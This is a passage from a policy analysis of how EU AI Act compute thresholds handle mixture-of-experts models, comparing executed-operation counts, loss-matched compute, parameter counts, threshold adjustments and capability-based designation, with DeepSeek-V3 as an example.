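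How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact capabilities to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. If the leading developers all use similarly sparse designs, executed operations still indicate whose models are likely to be the most capable, since the same multiplier applies to everyone. The gap is a defect in a law intended to catch every model above some fixed level of danger, and the gap widens if the gain from sparsity grows with compute.

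### Counting dense-equivalent compute or all parameters

A law could use loss-matched dense compute instead, so that equally good models have the same duties whatever their design. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose something similar for other techniques. They examine four ways to get a better model without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing earlier models, adding parameters to a trained model, and spending more compute on answering questions. These are meant as examples and don't include sparsity. For reuse, which includes training a small model on a larger one's output, they estimate compute savings of up to 10 times and propose lowering the threshold by the same factor, to 1e24 in the EU and 1e25 in the United States.

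Applied to MoE models, this approach would divide the EU threshold by a factor of 3 to 7, giving 3.3e24 to 1.4e24 FLOP. That is the same as counting loss-matched compute, since a run with compute $C$ and gain $g$ exceeds the threshold $T$ in both cases when

$$C > \frac{T}{g} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad gC > T$$

Pistillo and Villalobos defend adjustments of this kind partly because they think fairness requires treating equally capable models the same way. The argument applies just as well to sparsity. Sparsity gains of 3 to 7 times save 67–86% of the compute, compared with the 20–76% they estimate for adding parameters to a trained model. But they admit that existing estimates of such savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Adjusting for sparsity is harder still because the saving depends on the design and the size of the run, so one divisor for all MoE models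 would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Under the Act, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects it to estimate the compute before the main run starts. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will cross the threshold about one to three weeks before that run. The model's loss isn't known then, so the developer would have to predict the gain from published scaling laws. For a design with one in 32 experts active, the predicted gains at 1e25 FLOP range from 13-fold to more than 10,000-fold.

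Even the narrower range of 3 to 7 is too wide for the Commission's standard, which asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. That range puts DeepSeek-V3's loss-matched compute between 9.9e24 and 2.3e25, and no single figure is within 30% of both. To settle a dispute, somebody would have to train dense models using compute close to the threshold.

A May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote in a footnote, used a version of this idea. It covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 1e26 operations in 2024. Tying the comparison to 2024 would have kept the baseline from shifting as training methods improved. But Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 1e26 operations at the end of that year, so a developer would have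 had to compare its model with one that apparently didn't exist. The draft also didn't specify whether the comparison model was dense or sparse. The legislature replaced this test with the fixed number and the cost requirement.

Counting all parameters would avoid these problems but regulate sparse models more strictly than dense models that perform as well. An MoE model with DeepSeek-V3's sparsity ratio of 18 would reach the 1e25 threshold after executing 5.5e23 operations. Even with a sevenfold efficiency gain from sparsity, it would perform like a dense model trained with 3.9e24 FLOP, which the law would exempt. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to build dense models that use more chips and energy for the same result.

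### Moving the number

Lawmakers can also keep the counting rule and change the threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must change it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or better hardware. The Commission would use a delegated act, which changes details of a law without the full legislative process. If the law counts executed operations, the spread of MoE models is such an algorithmic improvement.

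The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down, and there are reasons for both. Erben and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if it is supposed to catch the same capabilities over time. But the risk from a capability may fall as society gets used to it and builds defences against it, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Regulators' limited staff is another. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 1e26, because they think 1e25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. They would like regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 1e25 at the end of 2024.

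The two aims lead to very different thresholds. Suppose the threshold of 1e25 was right when the Act entered into force in August 2024. To catch the same level of capability two years later, the Commission would have to lower it to about 1.1e24 if algorithms improved 3x a year, or to 1e23 if they improved 10x. But 1e23 is the Commission's criterion for any general-purpose model, so the separate category for the most advanced ones would disappear. If the threshold instead followed the compute of frontier runs, which Epoch AI estimates grows 5x a year, it would rise to 2.5e26. Under that approach, efficiency gains from sparsity are no reason to lower the threshold, as long as the leading developers all have them.

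A regulator who lowers the threshold has to keep the adjustment consistent with the counting rule. In the earlier example of three years at 3x a year, algorithmic efficiency grew 27-fold, including a factor of 7 from sparsity. If the rule counts executed operations, the full adjustment would lower a threshold of 1e25 to 3.7e23. If it counts loss-matched compute, each developer's figure already includes the factor of 7, so the threshold should fall only 3.9-fold, to 2.6e24. Lowering it 27-fold in that case would make the rule seven times too strict for MoE models.

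Lowering the threshold for everyone also affects developers who don't use the new method. If the Commission divided the threshold by 7 to catch sparse models, a dense model trained with 2e24 FLOP would become subject to the rules, although it is much weaker than the models the original threshold targeted. The total burden may be small, since few companies still train large dense models, but it would fall mostly on smaller developers with older methods. Frequent changes also make planning harder. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, and large training runs last about two to four months, so a developer could start training under one threshold and finish under another unless the rules specify which date counts.

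One possible compromise is to set a lower threshold for MoE models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a similar approach for models that improve by computing for longer when they answer. It proposes a threshold of 1e26 FLOP for pre-training and a lower one, perhaps 1e24, for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit from longer computation. But lawmakers would have to define the MoE category, and sparsity comes in degrees. A developer who made a few layers slightly sparse could face the lower threshold with almost no gain in efficiency. Making the threshold depend on the sparsity ratio would avoid this problem, but the law would then need an agreed formula for the gain.

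### Tests of capability and size

The AI Act doesn't rely entirely on compute. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. The total number of parameters is reasonable evidence here, because using it doesn't require counting inactive parameters as compute. Erben and colleagues consider this route a reason not to worry too much about models that the threshold misses.

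The counting rule mostly determines who has the burden of proof. If a model exceeds 1e25 FLOP, the company has to notify the European Commission and show that the presumption is wrong. The Commission advises companies that contest their classification to provide details such as architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples. A developer with a dense model slightly above the threshold could argue that it is far less capable than sparse models trained with the same compute. Below the threshold, the company doesn't have to notify anyone, and the Commission has to build the case for designation itself. If the Commission designates the model, the company's extra duties begin only when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months.

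Capability tests measure something much closer to what lawmakers care about than compute does, so a sparse design gives a developer no advantage. Ansari cites a critique by Sara Hooker, who argues that the link between training compute and risk isn't stable, in part because capability also depends on how people use a model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, responds that Hooker misjudges what thresholds can and should do. The case for compute is mainly practical, because regulators can estimate it before a model exists but can run benchmarks only on a trained model. It is also hard to connect a benchmark score to a specific danger as closely as a law would need.

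The comparison with "the most advanced models" also changes with every release. A company can calculate whether training a model will take more than 1e25 FLOP, but it can't be sure whether regulators will consider that model equivalent to the best ones months later. Using compute as a first filter and capability evidence for exceptions gives companies more certainty than capability tests alone, and it limits the number of models that regulators must examine.

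The threshold has to work reasonably well as a filter, because the Commission would have to find the exceptions itself. DeepSeek-V3's training compute, counted in executed operations, was a third of the threshold, yet the model performed close to the leading American models. To designate it, the Commission would have had to rely on evidence such as benchmark scores, model size and the number of users, which it would have had only after DeepSeek released the model.
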